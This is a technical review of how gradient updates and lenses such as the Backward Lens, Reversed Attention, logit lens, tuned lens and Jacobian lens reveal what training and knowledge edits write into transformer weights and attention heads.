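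ROME's formula includes a term, $C$, that addresses this problem. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix and the difference $v-k\,FF_2$ with the target's embedding makes ROME's update the same as the shift's, except for its scale and the token it takes the activations from. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) tested the two replacements separately on a 12-layer model of GPT-2 small's design. Without $C$, the edit still brought the target to rank five, but promoted it seventy times as far everywhere else. With $C$ in place and the target's own direction instead of the optimised $v$, the target reached the top ten and the loss on held-out text rose by 0.068. The full method brought the target to rank one and raised the loss by 0.611.

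So the token's embedding seems to be a serviceable substitute for the compute-heavy part of ROME, and the missing $C$ is the most likely reason for the shift's side effects. The evidence comes from one small model and from associations between pairs of tokens rather than real-world facts. It also doesn't explain why ROME does better on paraphrases, which may have more to do with editing at the subject's last token.

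Oskin's measurements also help explain why the shift works best in layers 30 to 40 of 48. Oskin added a small vector to the residual stream before a given layer and compared that vector with the resulting change at the end of the model. The cosine similarity was 0.11 for a vector added before layer 2, counting from 0, and between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the kind of vector, for one added before layer 11, the last layer. Later layers bury or transform a vector added early, and a raw token embedding, unlike an error vector, isn't corrected for this.

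### Other ways to write tokens into weights

Katz and colleagues name Knowledge Neurons, the editor that chooses neurons by their gradients, as the closest precedent for the shift. According to Meng and colleagues, it selects about ten neurons or fewer and adds scaled token embeddings to their output weights. It did badly in their comparison, though it writes the same kind of vector as the shift. One difference is that the shift writes to all 6,400 neurons in proportion to their activations, which guarantees that the edited prompt triggers the whole change. The two methods also differ in layers and strengths, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of this difference.

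Oskin installed a rule of the form "after token A, predict token B" by editing only one neuron, chosen because the model hardly used it. The neuron's input weights come from the layer's average input when A is the current token, and its output weights are B's embedding minus the average embedding. Neither set of weights requires training. Where A occurred, B moved from rank 578 to rank 1. Elsewhere, B's rank went from 778 to 782, and the held-out loss rose from 3.173 to 3.181.

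By Oskin's stricter criterion, only 32% of the edits to MLP neurons succeeded. B had to reach the top ten after A without gaining elsewhere, and held-out loss had to rise by less than 10%. A rule about adjacent tokens is also much less specific than a fact, because it applies after every A, whatever the sentence is about.

Some 2026 systems write to the same matrix while a model reads. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, use $FF_2$ as a short-term memory for long documents. The model processes the text in chunks, and after each chunk it updates the matrix. In the simplest version, the update is

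$$FF_2 \leftarrow FF_2 + \eta\sum_i x_i^{\top}e_{i+1}$$

where $e_{i+1}$ is the embedding of the token that came next. This is forward pass shifting at every position, with the document itself supplying the targets.

Feng and colleagues prove that when a token recurs, such an update raises the logit of the token that followed it the first time and barely changes the others. The proof assumes that token embeddings are almost orthogonal and that the other positions contribute nothing on average. The second assumption fails for CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts because their activations overlap with those of the edited prompt.

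The working system mixes the embeddings of nearby tokens and passes them through a trained matrix, rather than writing plain embeddings. After the researchers further trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base to use these writes, it did better on tasks with up to 128,000 tokens of context. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) moves further from the vocabulary and writes the hidden state that the model computes at the next position. Both choices suggest that a raw token embedding is convenient to write but isn't the most useful vector. Both systems use models built or adapted to use their own writes, so they can't show how ordinary training stores facts.

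The same approach can be used to stop a model from reciting passages it has memorised. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces what selected neurons write and leaves their activations alone. Switching a neuron off would remove everything it contributes, including to unrelated features. But the replacement still takes effect wherever the neuron is active, so the researchers measure the side effects.

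### Does the model believe the new answer?

Katz and colleagues warn that their results could blur the difference between editing and "output shifting". A model that had really learned that Messi plays for Paris would presumably use that fact when asked about his teammates and stay consistent with it over several paragraphs. The benchmark checks one prediction per prompt. When a target has several tokens, the method writes only the first, and the model has to supply the rest.

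The fluency scores also don't show whether the edit lasts. N-gram entropy measures how varied the generated text is, so a model could score well even if it reverted to "Barcelona" in its second sentence. Katz and colleagues didn't check longer generations for the new fact.

*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) added a single neuron to each of three language models and trained only that neuron, including on long passages. The paper concluded that one neuron has enough capacity for typical edits. This suggests that one neuron's output weights can lead to an answer many tokens long, although these weights came from training and not from a token's embedding.

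For edits deep in the network, *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) writes the average difference between a layer's internal states in contrasting contexts, and doesn't write token embeddings either. The model has an unusual architecture designed so that people can read its units, but only about half of its MLP units decode to a category of words. The concepts that don't decode are abstract, and there may be no suitable token embedding to write for them.

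An edit also has more chances to cause errors in longer texts. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) traces some unwanted changes to attention. An edited MLP can produce hidden states that attention layers mistakenly focus on, so the edit affects unrelated predictions. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit* (2025) treats failed edits and altered neighbouring facts as the two basic challenges even for specialised editors (ROME, MEMIT and two later methods), on models up to the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

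## How attention layers are updated

All the readings so far come from MLP layers, because Katz and colleagues left attention out of their study, but a training step changes the attention weights too. In *Reversed Attention* (2024, published at NAACL 2025), Katz and Wolf worked through the backward pass of GPT's attention layers and found a matrix with one entry for every pair of tokens in the prompt. Each entry describes how the loss would change if one token attended slightly more to another. After an update towards "Paris", the matrix therefore shows which earlier tokens the model will attend to more, and which less.

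### Queries, keys and values

GPT-2 XL has 25 parallel attention heads in each of its 48 layers, or 1,200 in total. Every head has four small matrices of its own. Three of them turn the layer's input $x_i$ at position $i$, which has 1,600 numbers, into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each:

$$q_i = x_iW_q,\qquad k_i = x_iW_k,\qquad v_i = x_iW_v$$

The head compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. Each comparison gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

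$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $d_h$ is 64, the length of a query. The head then averages the values with these weights and uses its fourth matrix, $W_o$, to write the result into the residual stream:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \text{output}_i = o_iW_o$$

Queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from. Values and $W_o$ determine what the head adds to the stream.

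### Working backwards through one head

The gradient of each of the four matrices is again a sum of outer products, so only the error vectors need working out.

For $W_o$, the error vector $\delta_i$ is the residual stream's error vector just after the attention layer. The update shifts the head's output in the direction opposite $\delta_i$, as in the second matrix of an MLP.

Going back through $W_o$ gives the error vector at the head's average of values, $e_i=\delta_iW_o^{\top}$. A value affects every position that attends to it, so its error vector collects the errors from all of them:

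$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}=\sum_{i\ge j}A_{ij}\,e_i$$

If "of" places 20% of its attention on "France", the value at "France" receives 20% of the error at "of".

Next come the attention weights. The loss responds to $A_{ij}$ at the rate $b_{ij}=e_i\cdot v_j$, which is negative if more weight on token $j$ would lower the loss. But the weights in a row must add up to 1, so raising one score takes weight away from the other tokens. The derivative of the softmax accounts for this by subtracting the average of $b$ over the row:

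$$R_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,A_{ij}\Big(b_{ij}-\sum_{k\le i}A_{ik}\,b_{ik}\Big)$$

$R_{ij}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$. A token cannot attend to later ones, so $R$, like $A$, is zero above the diagonal. Katz and Wolf call it Reversed Attention because of the part it plays in the last step:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q_i}=\sum_{j\le i}R_{ij}\,k_j,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_j}=\sum_{i\ge j}R_{ij}\,q_i$$

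$A$ mixes the values in the forward pass, while in the backward pass $R$ mixes the keys to update the queries and mixes the queries to update the keys. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a separate derivation of the same formulas for a single head.

Katz and Wolf leave out normalisation and rotary position embeddings, which Llama 2 and GPT-J use to rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The formula for $R$ still holds with the rotation because it starts from the scores, but the error vectors of the queries and keys would have to be rotated back.

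### One row of the matrix

Suppose "of" attends to three tokens and the target is "Paris". The numbers below are invented, and $R$ is shown before division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, which scales all its entries equally.

| Attended token | Attention weight | $b$ | $R$ | Weight after subtracting $R$ from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 60% | 0 | 0.18 | 52.6% |
| Italy | 20% | 0.5 | 0.16 | 17.9% |
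| France | 20% | −2 | −0.34 | 29.5% |

The attention-weighted average of $b$ is −0.3. Extra weight on the first token would do no harm in itself, but its entry in $R$ is still positive because that weight would help more on other tokens. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that this gradient has the form of a policy update in reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if it did better than average.

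Each row of $R$ sums to zero, so an increase for "France" must be offset by decreases elsewhere. A token that gets a lot of attention but has no useful content is a likely candidate for a decrease. The factor $A_{ij}$ also keeps the entry close to zero for a token that gets almost no attention, however useful its value would be. If a head already places all its attention on one token, the row is all zeros, because the average equals that token's own $b$. So $R$ is largest for heads that divide their attention between tokens with very different effects on the loss.

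### Together or apart

Training subtracts the gradient. For one position, the change to $W_q$ therefore moves the query, on a rerun, by

$$\Delta q_i=-\eta\,\lVert x_i\rVert^2\sum_{j\le i}R_{ij}\,k_j$$

A negative $R_{ij}$ adds a copy of the key to the query, which pulls the two together and tends to raise the score, while a positive $R_{ij}$ pushes them apart. The keys are updated in the same way.

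Katz and Wolf's main text contains a sign error. They note that gradient descent uses a negative learning rate and conclude that positive entries move a query and a key towards each other, but a negative multiple of a positive entry moves them apart. The caption of the accompanying figure gives the correct rule, that the two approach each other when the entry is negative. Agarwal and colleagues state the same rule, and Katz and Wolf's patching experiment, described below, works only when they multiply $R$ by a negative number.

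The sign shows which way gradient descent pushes a score, but the score doesn't always move that way. For example, the keys of "Italy" and "France" are probably similar, so adding one to the query and subtracting the other would largely cancel out, leaving mostly what distinguishes the two countries. The only certainty is that the combined effect of a small enough step will not raise the loss.

The values change in the same step. If "of" attends to "France", the value at "France" moves against the error at "of". This makes $b$ more negative and strengthens the pull on the query in the next step. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop that makes heads specialise. They support this with the derivation and with simulations on small synthetic tasks.

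### Tomatoes, Italy and France

In their first example, Katz and Wolf gave GPT-2 small the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of", with "tomato" as the target. They computed the size of $A$ and of $R$ for every head. Many heads had a large $A$ but few had a large $R$, and the two sizes did not appear to be related.

In the head with the second-largest $R$, the newline that begins the input received the most attention in the forward pass. The most prominent row of $R$ was the one for "of", and the most prominent entry in that row was in the column for "tomato". The newline's entry in the row had the opposite sign, so the update moves the query at "of" towards the key of "tomato" and away from the key of the newline. When Katz and Wolf changed the target to "cherry", the same head still had one of the largest matrices, but the most prominent entry was now in the column for "Cherry".

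Part of this pattern follows from the setup. The loss covers only the prediction after "of", and the head is in layer 11 of a 12-layer model, so the other rows have little or no effect on the loss. Each row adds up to zero, and the newline was the most likely token to offset "tomato" because it had most of the attention. The choice of "tomato" over "type" or "is" depends on the trained weights, but the example is easy because the prompt contains the answer.

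The second example is harder because the target doesn't occur in the prompt. GPT-2 XL continued "I like Italy and France. I visited the city of" with "Florence". With "Paris" as the target, head 8 in layer 30, one of the heads with the largest $R$, had a negative entry for "France" and a positive one for "Italy", so the update strengthened the link to "France". With "Rome" as the target, the update strengthened the link to "Italy". The description of the "Rome" case in the paper's appendix is garbled, but the caption of the maps is clear. The forward attention was identical in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the target. OPT-350m, a model from Meta, continued the prompt with "Rome". With "Paris" as the target, the largest of its 384 matrices had the same pattern as in GPT-2 XL.

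In OPT-350m, the matrix of the eleventh-ranked head looked blank on the same colour scale, and the head attended only to the first token in the forward pass. Katz and Wolf take this to illustrate that heads with a small $R$ are barely updated, but that is true only of their query and key matrices. $R$ doesn't occur in the gradients of $W_v$ and $W_o$, so an update can still greatly change the output of a head that attends to a single token.

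Katz and Wolf show the heads with the largest matrices for a handful of prompts. They don't count how often such a head points to a word a person would have chosen.

### Ranking the heads

If heads with a large $R$ matter for the answer, then switching them on first should quickly restore a model's accuracy. Katz and Wolf tested this by switching off all the heads and then switching them back on in a chosen order. They plotted accuracy against the share of active heads and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means the order put useful heads earlier.

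They ordered the heads by the average size of $R$ over 25 examples and compared this ordering with a random one and with orderings based on the size of the forward attention matrix and on causal mediation. Causal mediation, which is related to the causal tracing used to locate facts, changes one head's output at a time and measures the effect on the answer. One version sets the output to zero and another replaces it with an average. They tested GPT-2 XL, OPT-1.3B, GPT-J and Llama2-7B on 21 simple tasks. Six tasks used ordinary sentences, such as "The capital city of Sierra Leone is", and fifteen used a bare question-and-answer format in which the model must infer the task from solved examples.

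On the bare format, Reversed Attention did better than causal mediation once the prompt contained several examples. For antonyms in GPT-2 XL with one example, the area was 0.07 for Reversed Attention and 0.15 for causal mediation. With five examples, it was 0.32 and 0.27. For matching athletes to their sports with five examples, the area was 0.44 for Reversed Attention, 0.34 for causal mediation and 0.21 for a random order. Across the four models, Reversed Attention gave the best order on most tasks with five or ten examples.

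The table below shows the results for the ordinary sentences without examples. The mediation columns show the better of the two versions for each task, in whichever direction worked.

| Task | GPT-2 XL, mediation | GPT-2 XL, Reversed Attention | Llama 2, mediation | Llama 2, Reversed Attention | Llama 2, smallest forward attention first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company to headquarters | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
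| Country to capital | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Landmark to country | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Athlete to sport | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Present to past tense | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Product to company | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Mediation performs better than Reversed Attention on all six tasks in GPT-2 XL and worse on five of six in Llama 2. Katz and Wolf conclude that Reversed Attention is better in larger models that were already accurate. The evidence for this comes mostly from Llama 2, because mediation performs better on five of the six tasks in GPT-J, which is nearly as large.

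The last column is a more serious problem. Katz and Wolf's main comparison orders the forward attention matrices from largest to smallest, which does worse than chance on most tasks. The opposite order, which they report only in the appendix, matches or beats Reversed Attention on half of these tasks in Llama 2. A large forward matrix usually means that the head places nearly all its attention on one token, often the first, so the smallest-first order leaves the heads that do the least until last. Reversed Attention also ranks such heads low, as the algebra requires, and some of its success may come from that alone. That can't be the whole explanation, because with five examples in Llama 2, Reversed Attention scored 0.66 on naming the next item in a sequence, against 0.47 for the smallest-first order, and 0.70 against 0.55 on past tenses.

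Reversed Attention's clearest advantage over mediation is speed. It takes one forward and one backward pass per example, while mediation in GPT-2 XL takes a forward pass for each of the 1,200 heads.

Katz and Wolf acknowledge that other gradient-based methods might work as well, but they didn't test any. An obvious candidate multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) uses a version of this to find the parts of an image that an answer depends on, and credits the idea to Chefer and colleagues.

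Nobody appears to have repeated the head-ranking test. The nearest later work is *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* by Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), who looked for heads that help a model choose, for example, the right German pronoun for "it". They forced individual heads to put 99% of their attention on a relevant word and recorded which of these changes improved accuracy. They then tested whether gradients with respect to the attention weights could identify the same heads. Gradients of the ordinary loss on the correct word mostly could not, with an average precision (1 is a perfect ranking) of 0.005 in EuroLLM 1.7B, 0.020 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.036 in Gemma 3 1B. A loss that compares the correct word with the wrong alternatives raised these figures to 0.54, 0.58 and 0.45.

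This doesn't refute Katz and Wolf, since Maka and colleagues used the gradient of the weights rather than $R$ and looked only at selected pairs of words. But Katz and Wolf also use the ordinary loss, which falls when a head makes pronouns in general more likely. This probably obscures the heads that affect which pronoun the model predicts. Maka and colleagues still test the top-ranked heads by intervention, because a gradient measured at the current attention weights may not predict the effect of a large change to them.

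### Adding the matrix to the forward pass

Katz and Wolf's second experiment, attention patching, changes where a model attends without changing its parameters. They average each head's $R$ over 25 solved examples, multiply it by −30, and add the result to the head's attention weights on a new prompt. All the prompts need the same length and format, or corresponding entries of $R$ would refer to different words. Maka and colleagues use the same name for a different technique, which replaces a head's attention map with one from another input.

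The algebra predicts that the patched weights still add up to 1, although some can become negative. It also predicts that, for a small multiple of $R$, the loss on the example $R$ came from falls in proportion to how much $b$ varies across the attended tokens. It doesn't predict that an average of $R$ over 25 examples will work on a new prompt, or that a multiple as large as 30 will work.

The accuracies below are for prompts without any solved examples. As a baseline, Katz and Wolf added the average forward attention instead.

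| Task | GPT-2 XL | With forward attention | With Reversed Attention | OPT-1.3B | With forward attention | With Reversed Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word | 0% | 0% | 94% | 1% | 0% | 78% |
| Pick the middle of three words | 46% | 30% | 100% | 11% | 3% | 100% |
| Give the next item | 3% | 0% | 16% | 9% | 0% | 53% |
| Give the antonym | 0% | 1% | 8% | 2% | 1% | 24% |

With one solved example in the prompt, patching raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on antonyms from 18% to 56%, about the same as with ten examples and no patching. The 25 solved examples still reach the model through the averaged matrices, although Katz and Wolf say that patching can match prompting with several examples without giving the model examples to learn from.

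The method works best when the answer is a word in the prompt or a close variant of one. Accuracy at naming a landmark's country stayed at 0% in both models, although GPT-2 XL gets 44% right with ten examples, so many of the answers are stored in the model. In OPT-1.3B, accuracy at translating into French never rose above 4%. Redirecting attention can evidently make a model copy the middle word of three, but it wasn't enough to make it retrieve a country that the prompt doesn't mention. Katz and Wolf present patching as a check that the matrix is meaningful, and note that ordinary training does better.

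### Which word to consult, and which to say

The labels on $R$ are the prompt's own tokens, so reading it doesn't require multiplying by the unembedding matrix. The artefacts that put "VIDIA" into the MLP readings therefore can't occur. However, $R$ can only show words already in the prompt. For the Messi prompt, it could show that training links "for" more strongly to "Messi", but it would not include "Paris".

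The vocabulary enters through $b$, which one can also write as

$$b_{ij}=\delta_i\cdot(v_jW_o)$$

The vector in brackets is what the head would write at position $i$ if it attended only to token $j$. The logit lens can decode both this vector and $\delta_i$. When "France" has a strongly negative $b$, the vector the head would copy from "France" points in the direction that training pushes the stream at "of". Decoding that vector would show whether it contains "Paris", some more general idea of France, or something with no clear meaning. Katz and Wolf don't report such readings.

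They also caution that $R$ shows how training would repurpose a head, which may differ from what the head does now. Some heads already link "iPod" to "Apple" in their weights, and training would change such a link through $W_v$ and $W_o$, which $R$ leaves out. The error vectors of $W_o$ can be decoded in the same way as those of an MLP's second matrix. But these are the residual stream's error vectors, which all the heads in a layer share, so they don't distinguish one head's update from another's.

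## How far the vocabulary reading can be trusted

The Backward Lens depends on the unembedding matrix twice. Backpropagation first multiplies by it to turn one derivative per token into a vector as long as the residual stream. The lens then multiplies by it again to turn an error vector back into one score per token. Either step can produce a misleading word, because the first discards information and the second treats a vector from layer 5 as if it came from the top of the model.

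### What the output layer discards

For one prediction in GPT-2 medium, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits are a list of 50,257 numbers, which a matrix maps to an error vector of only 1,024. Many different lists therefore give the same error vector. Any list is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one that determines the error vector and one that the matrix maps to zero.

In the three-token example, the list for "Barcelona", "Paris" and "the" splits like this:

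$$(0.7,\,-0.9,\,0.2) = (0.25,\,-0.9,\,-0.25) + (0.45,\,0,\,0.45)$$

The last term is the lost part. It would require lowering "Barcelona" and "the" by the same amount, which is impossible because their embeddings are opposite. Its length is about 55% of the full list's. In the surviving part, the derivative for "the" has changed sign, which is why the update raised "the".

Godey and Artzi measured this split in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, using 10,000 web documents. In these models, the lost part has 95% to 99% of the norm (the length) of the logit gradient. That sounds as if only 1% to 5% survives, but the lengths of perpendicular vectors combine by squares:

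$$\sqrt{1-0.95^2}\approx 0.31, \qquad \sqrt{1-0.99^2}\approx 0.14$$

The surviving part therefore has about 14% to 31% of the original length. For a perpendicular projection, this ratio equals the cosine similarity between the surviving part and the original, and the cosines Godey and Artzi report are indeed mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

A large loss is expected when 50,257 numbers are compressed into 1,024. A random subspace of that size would keep about 14% of a typical vector's length. A better-chosen subspace could keep more. In a one-billion-weight Pythia model, fewer than 1,000 well-chosen directions would capture 70% of the logit gradient over a batch. But training doesn't optimize the unembedding matrix to capture the logit gradient, and in OLMo 2 1B the lost fraction stayed almost constant throughout training.

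The Backward Lens still describes the update that the MLP and attention weights receive, because the lost part never reaches them. It is a poorer guide to the full list of derivatives, which includes the lost part. The gradient of the unembedding matrix is an exception because it uses the full list.

The compression also changes which tokens stand out. In Llama 3.1 70B, the target's coefficient keeps its sign, and the next five to ten largest coefficients shrink a lot but still correlate with their original values. Tokens the model gave very low probability make up a larger share of what remains, and Godey and Artzi describe this as noise.

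Some of this noise has a recognisable source. In the sentence about John Wayne's birth, the reading for "Wayne" included its spelling variants but also "Rooney", "Arkham" and "Detroit", presumably because of the footballer Wayne Rooney, Batman's Wayne family and the Michigan suburb of Wayne. The reading for "1907" included nearby years, but also "metry", "amon" and "Continued". The target always had the largest coefficient. These readings come from the output matrix alone, so a stray fragment in a Backward Lens table may have nothing to do with the transformer layers.

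Multiplying by the unembedding matrix again distorts the surviving part further. In the three-token example, the lens gives scores of (0.5, −0.9, −0.5) instead of (0.25, −0.9, −0.25), because "Barcelona" and "the" lie on the same axis and that axis counts twice. In a real vocabulary, the many spellings of one name should amplify each other's scores in the same way.

Godey and Artzi also argue that the compression slows training. They trained eight models with about two billion weights each. All had the same six transformer layers, but their output layers passed through bottlenecks of between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The model with the widest bottleneck needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the one with the narrowest reached after 11 billion. However, a narrow output layer also restricts which probabilities a model can express, so this test cannot separate the two effects.

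Their second experiment used an artificial language called SpamLang, in which every sequence repeats one symbol. Suitable weights for predicting it exist at any vocabulary size. A small transformer with a width of 576 learned the language easily when it had 1,024 symbols, but none of the learning rates they tried worked well with 131,072. They point out that each symbol still occurred about 300 times with the larger vocabulary. But a sequence has 64 tokens, so the model saw only about five sequences for each symbol, compared with 625 at the smallest vocabulary. This difference could explain part of the failure. The measured compression doesn't depend on what caused the failure.

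### What an update in an early layer does at the output

The second distortion arises because later layers transform what an earlier layer writes. The following explanation is derived from the chain rule, not from experiments, and omits the final normalisation.

Suppose that the stream at some layer, at the last token, changes by a small vector $v$. To first order, the final vector then changes by $vM$, where $M$ is the Jacobian of the layers above, a matrix of derivatives with one entry for every pair of input and output coordinates. Backpropagation uses the transpose of the same matrix. If $g$ is the error vector at the top, the error vector at this layer is

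$$\delta = g\,M^{\top}$$

An update to $FF_2$ writes $-c\,\delta$ into the stream, where $c$ is the positive factor $\eta\lVert a\rVert^2$ from the proof of the shift. By the time this change reaches the top, it has passed through $M$:

$$\Delta h = -c\,\delta M = -c\,g\,M^{\top}M$$

Multiplying $\Delta h$ by the unembedding matrix $D$ gives the true first-order change in the logits, $-c\,g\,M^{\top}M\,D$. The plain logit lens decodes $\delta$ directly, so it computes $g\,M^{\top}D$ and omits the second factor, $M$.

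The omission makes no difference after the last layer, where $M$ is the identity matrix, and little where the remaining layers change the stream only slightly. At lower layers, it can reverse a reading. Suppose that in the three-token model the layers above turn every vector by 90 degrees, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$. The error vector $(0.5, -0.9)$ at the top then becomes $(-0.9, -0.5)$ at the lower layer, where the lens gives "Barcelona" a score of −0.9, "Paris" −0.5 and "the" 0.9. The update subtracts the error vector, so it appears to promote "Barcelona". But it writes a multiple of $(0.9, 0.5)$, which the layers above turn into a multiple of $(-0.5, 0.9)$, and this promotes "Paris".

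Trained layers are unlikely to rotate the whole residual stream this neatly, but the example shows that a reading from an early layer can be easy to read and still be wrong.

The same algebra limits what a corrected reading could reveal. The dot product of $\Delta h$ with $g$ is $-c\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, which is never positive. The update, carried through the exact Jacobian, therefore always moves the final vector against the error, whatever the layers above do. This is the usual guarantee that a small gradient step lowers the loss. If the layers only rotated their inputs, the corrected reading would show the same tokens at every depth, whether or not the network had learned anything. Finding "Paris" in it would therefore be less informative than finding it in the plain reading.

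The formula also holds for an earlier token such as "Messi" if $M$ describes how the stream at that token affects the final vector at "for". No direct copy of the error passes between positions, so there is even less reason to expect $M$ to resemble the identity matrix. This may be why the error vector at "Messi" decoded to fragments such as "vu" and "igmat".

### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

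Two lenses account for the later layers. One is the tuned lens of Belrose, Furman and colleagues, which uses an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) for each layer. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, training adjusts each map so that the decoded vector matches the model's final output distribution as closely as possible.

The Jacobian lens needs no such training. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of models made by Anthropic. For each layer $l$, they average the Jacobian over many contexts:

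$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad t'\ge t$$

The average covers one thousand prompts, all positions $t$ in them and all positions $t'$ from there onwards. With row vectors, and with $J_l$ arranged so that a small change $v$ becomes $vJ_l$, the lens is

$$\text{JL}(x) = \text{Softmax}(\text{ln}_f(x\,J_l)\,D)$$

Replacing $J_l$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens can show words that the model may produce later or not at all. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. In the last few layers, the top token was "edly", the rest of the word.

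The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens differ most when a model works something out in steps. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the last token, the Jacobian lens showed "Texas" at layer 25 and "Austin" later. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which favors showing "Austin" as soon as the vector makes that answer predictable. Gurnee and colleagues found that tuned lenses do tend to show the final answer early, and they consider them less useful for such prompts than even the plain logit lens.

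*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, uses the concept of basketball to explain how regression differs from the Jacobian. Regression, the approach behind the tuned lens, estimates what a model that represents basketball will represent by its final layer, which may include whatever usually accompanies basketball. The Jacobian estimates which outputs would become more likely if the model represented basketball very slightly more strongly.

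That argument is even stronger for error vectors than for activations. A derivative describes small changes, such as a small update, whereas an activation is a large vector for which the linear approximation may be poor. A tuned lens would also have learned its map from activations, and error vectors may not resemble them. The constant vector it adds could dominate the reading of a short error vector, much as the constant in GPT-2's normalisation produces "VIDIA" from a vector of zeros.

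There is good evidence that the Jacobian lens reads better than the logit lens, but only in certain layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that the two agree closely in the last several layers, and that the Jacobian lens finds meaningful words in some layers where the logit lens doesn't. In roughly the first third of the model, its readings are mostly noise. They don't know whether these early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or contain something the averaged matrix fails to read. Even in the middle layers, some readings make no sense to them.

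The reviewer found the quantitative comparisons fairly persuasive, but noted that the Jacobian lens does only slightly better than the logit lens when restricted to a single position. Most of its measured advantage comes from including later positions. The reviewer's team built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B and replicated the results with several languages and with misspelled words, but not those with poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities. The reviewer expects many false positives in practice.

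The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that readings in the later layers approach the model's output and provide little information. Like the other lenses, the Jacobian lens works mainly with single tokens, so it may not clearly show a concept that has no one-token name.

The choice of lens matters a lot in the lower half of a model. Zahedi and colleagues compared the directions that two lenses associate with the same word in Gemma 3 4B. The average cosine similarity over 203 words was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. At layer 8, the two lenses therefore compare an internal vector with almost unrelated directions.

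Averaging over contexts also makes the lens read some words less well than others. At a country's own token, the Jacobian lens ranked the country first or second from layer 1 onwards. Words from an antonym task and a translation task ranked only around 200th at their own tokens in layer 4, and words with more dictionary senses ranked worse. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the average preserves what a word does consistently, while an ambiguous word does different things in different contexts. Factual edits should be relatively easy to read, since many of their targets are names such as "BBC".

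### Reading an error vector through a Jacobian lens

No example of this has turned up, though one may exist. Gurnee and colleagues mention the Backward Lens as a separate line of work on how training writes information into weights. The closest attempt is by Petrowitsch and colleagues, who got mixed results when they decoded weight differences through a Jacobian lens in their fine-tuning comparisons.

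The two methods are more alike than this separation suggests. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes a token's score under the Jacobian lens as the dot product of the internal vector with a direction for that token, up to a scaling factor shared by all tokens. This direction is the token's embedding, scaled by the gain of the final normalisation and then multiplied by the transposed average Jacobian.

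Backpropagation also multiplies by a transposed Jacobian. Ignoring normalisation, the Jacobian lens direction for "Paris" at a given layer is therefore an average, over many prompts, of the direction backpropagation would send to that layer if the only goal were to raise the logit of "Paris". The error vectors of Katz and colleagues come from the same operation on a single prompt, but with the opposite sign and with "Barcelona" and the other tokens included. Reading one of these vectors through the Jacobian lens would mean comparing it with the average direction for every token in the vocabulary. This follows from the formulas, but it doesn't show that the readings would make sense.

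The Jacobian lens would be most interesting to try on the subject's tokens, where the plain lens has the weakest justification and including later positions helps. Seeing "Paris" instead of "vu" and "igmat" at "Messi" would be a significant finding, because the algebra guarantees that the update works through the prompt's own Jacobian, but not through an average over other prompts. A clear reading would suggest that the route from "Messi" to the answer resembles routes the model uses elsewhere. In the lowest layers, the reading might still be noise. Zahedi and colleagues' software already loads published Jacobian lenses for GPT-2, so the experiment looks feasible.

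One can also measure an update's effect on its own prompt without a lens, by adding a small negative multiple of the error vector to the stream, running the remaining layers, and seeing how the logits change. This would catch a mistake like the one in the rotation example, but it wouldn't show what the update tends to do on other prompts.

### Whether a readable word has any effect

A common objection is that lens readings are only correlational, since a word may be readable from a vector without playing any part in the model's answer. Strong evidence shows that this happens for activations. In Zahedi and colleagues' questions about capitals, the intermediate state or country was readable in the heatmap both at the city's token and at the position where the model answers. Replacing it at the city's token could redirect the answer 92% to 98% of the time, but the model didn't use it at the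 answer position.

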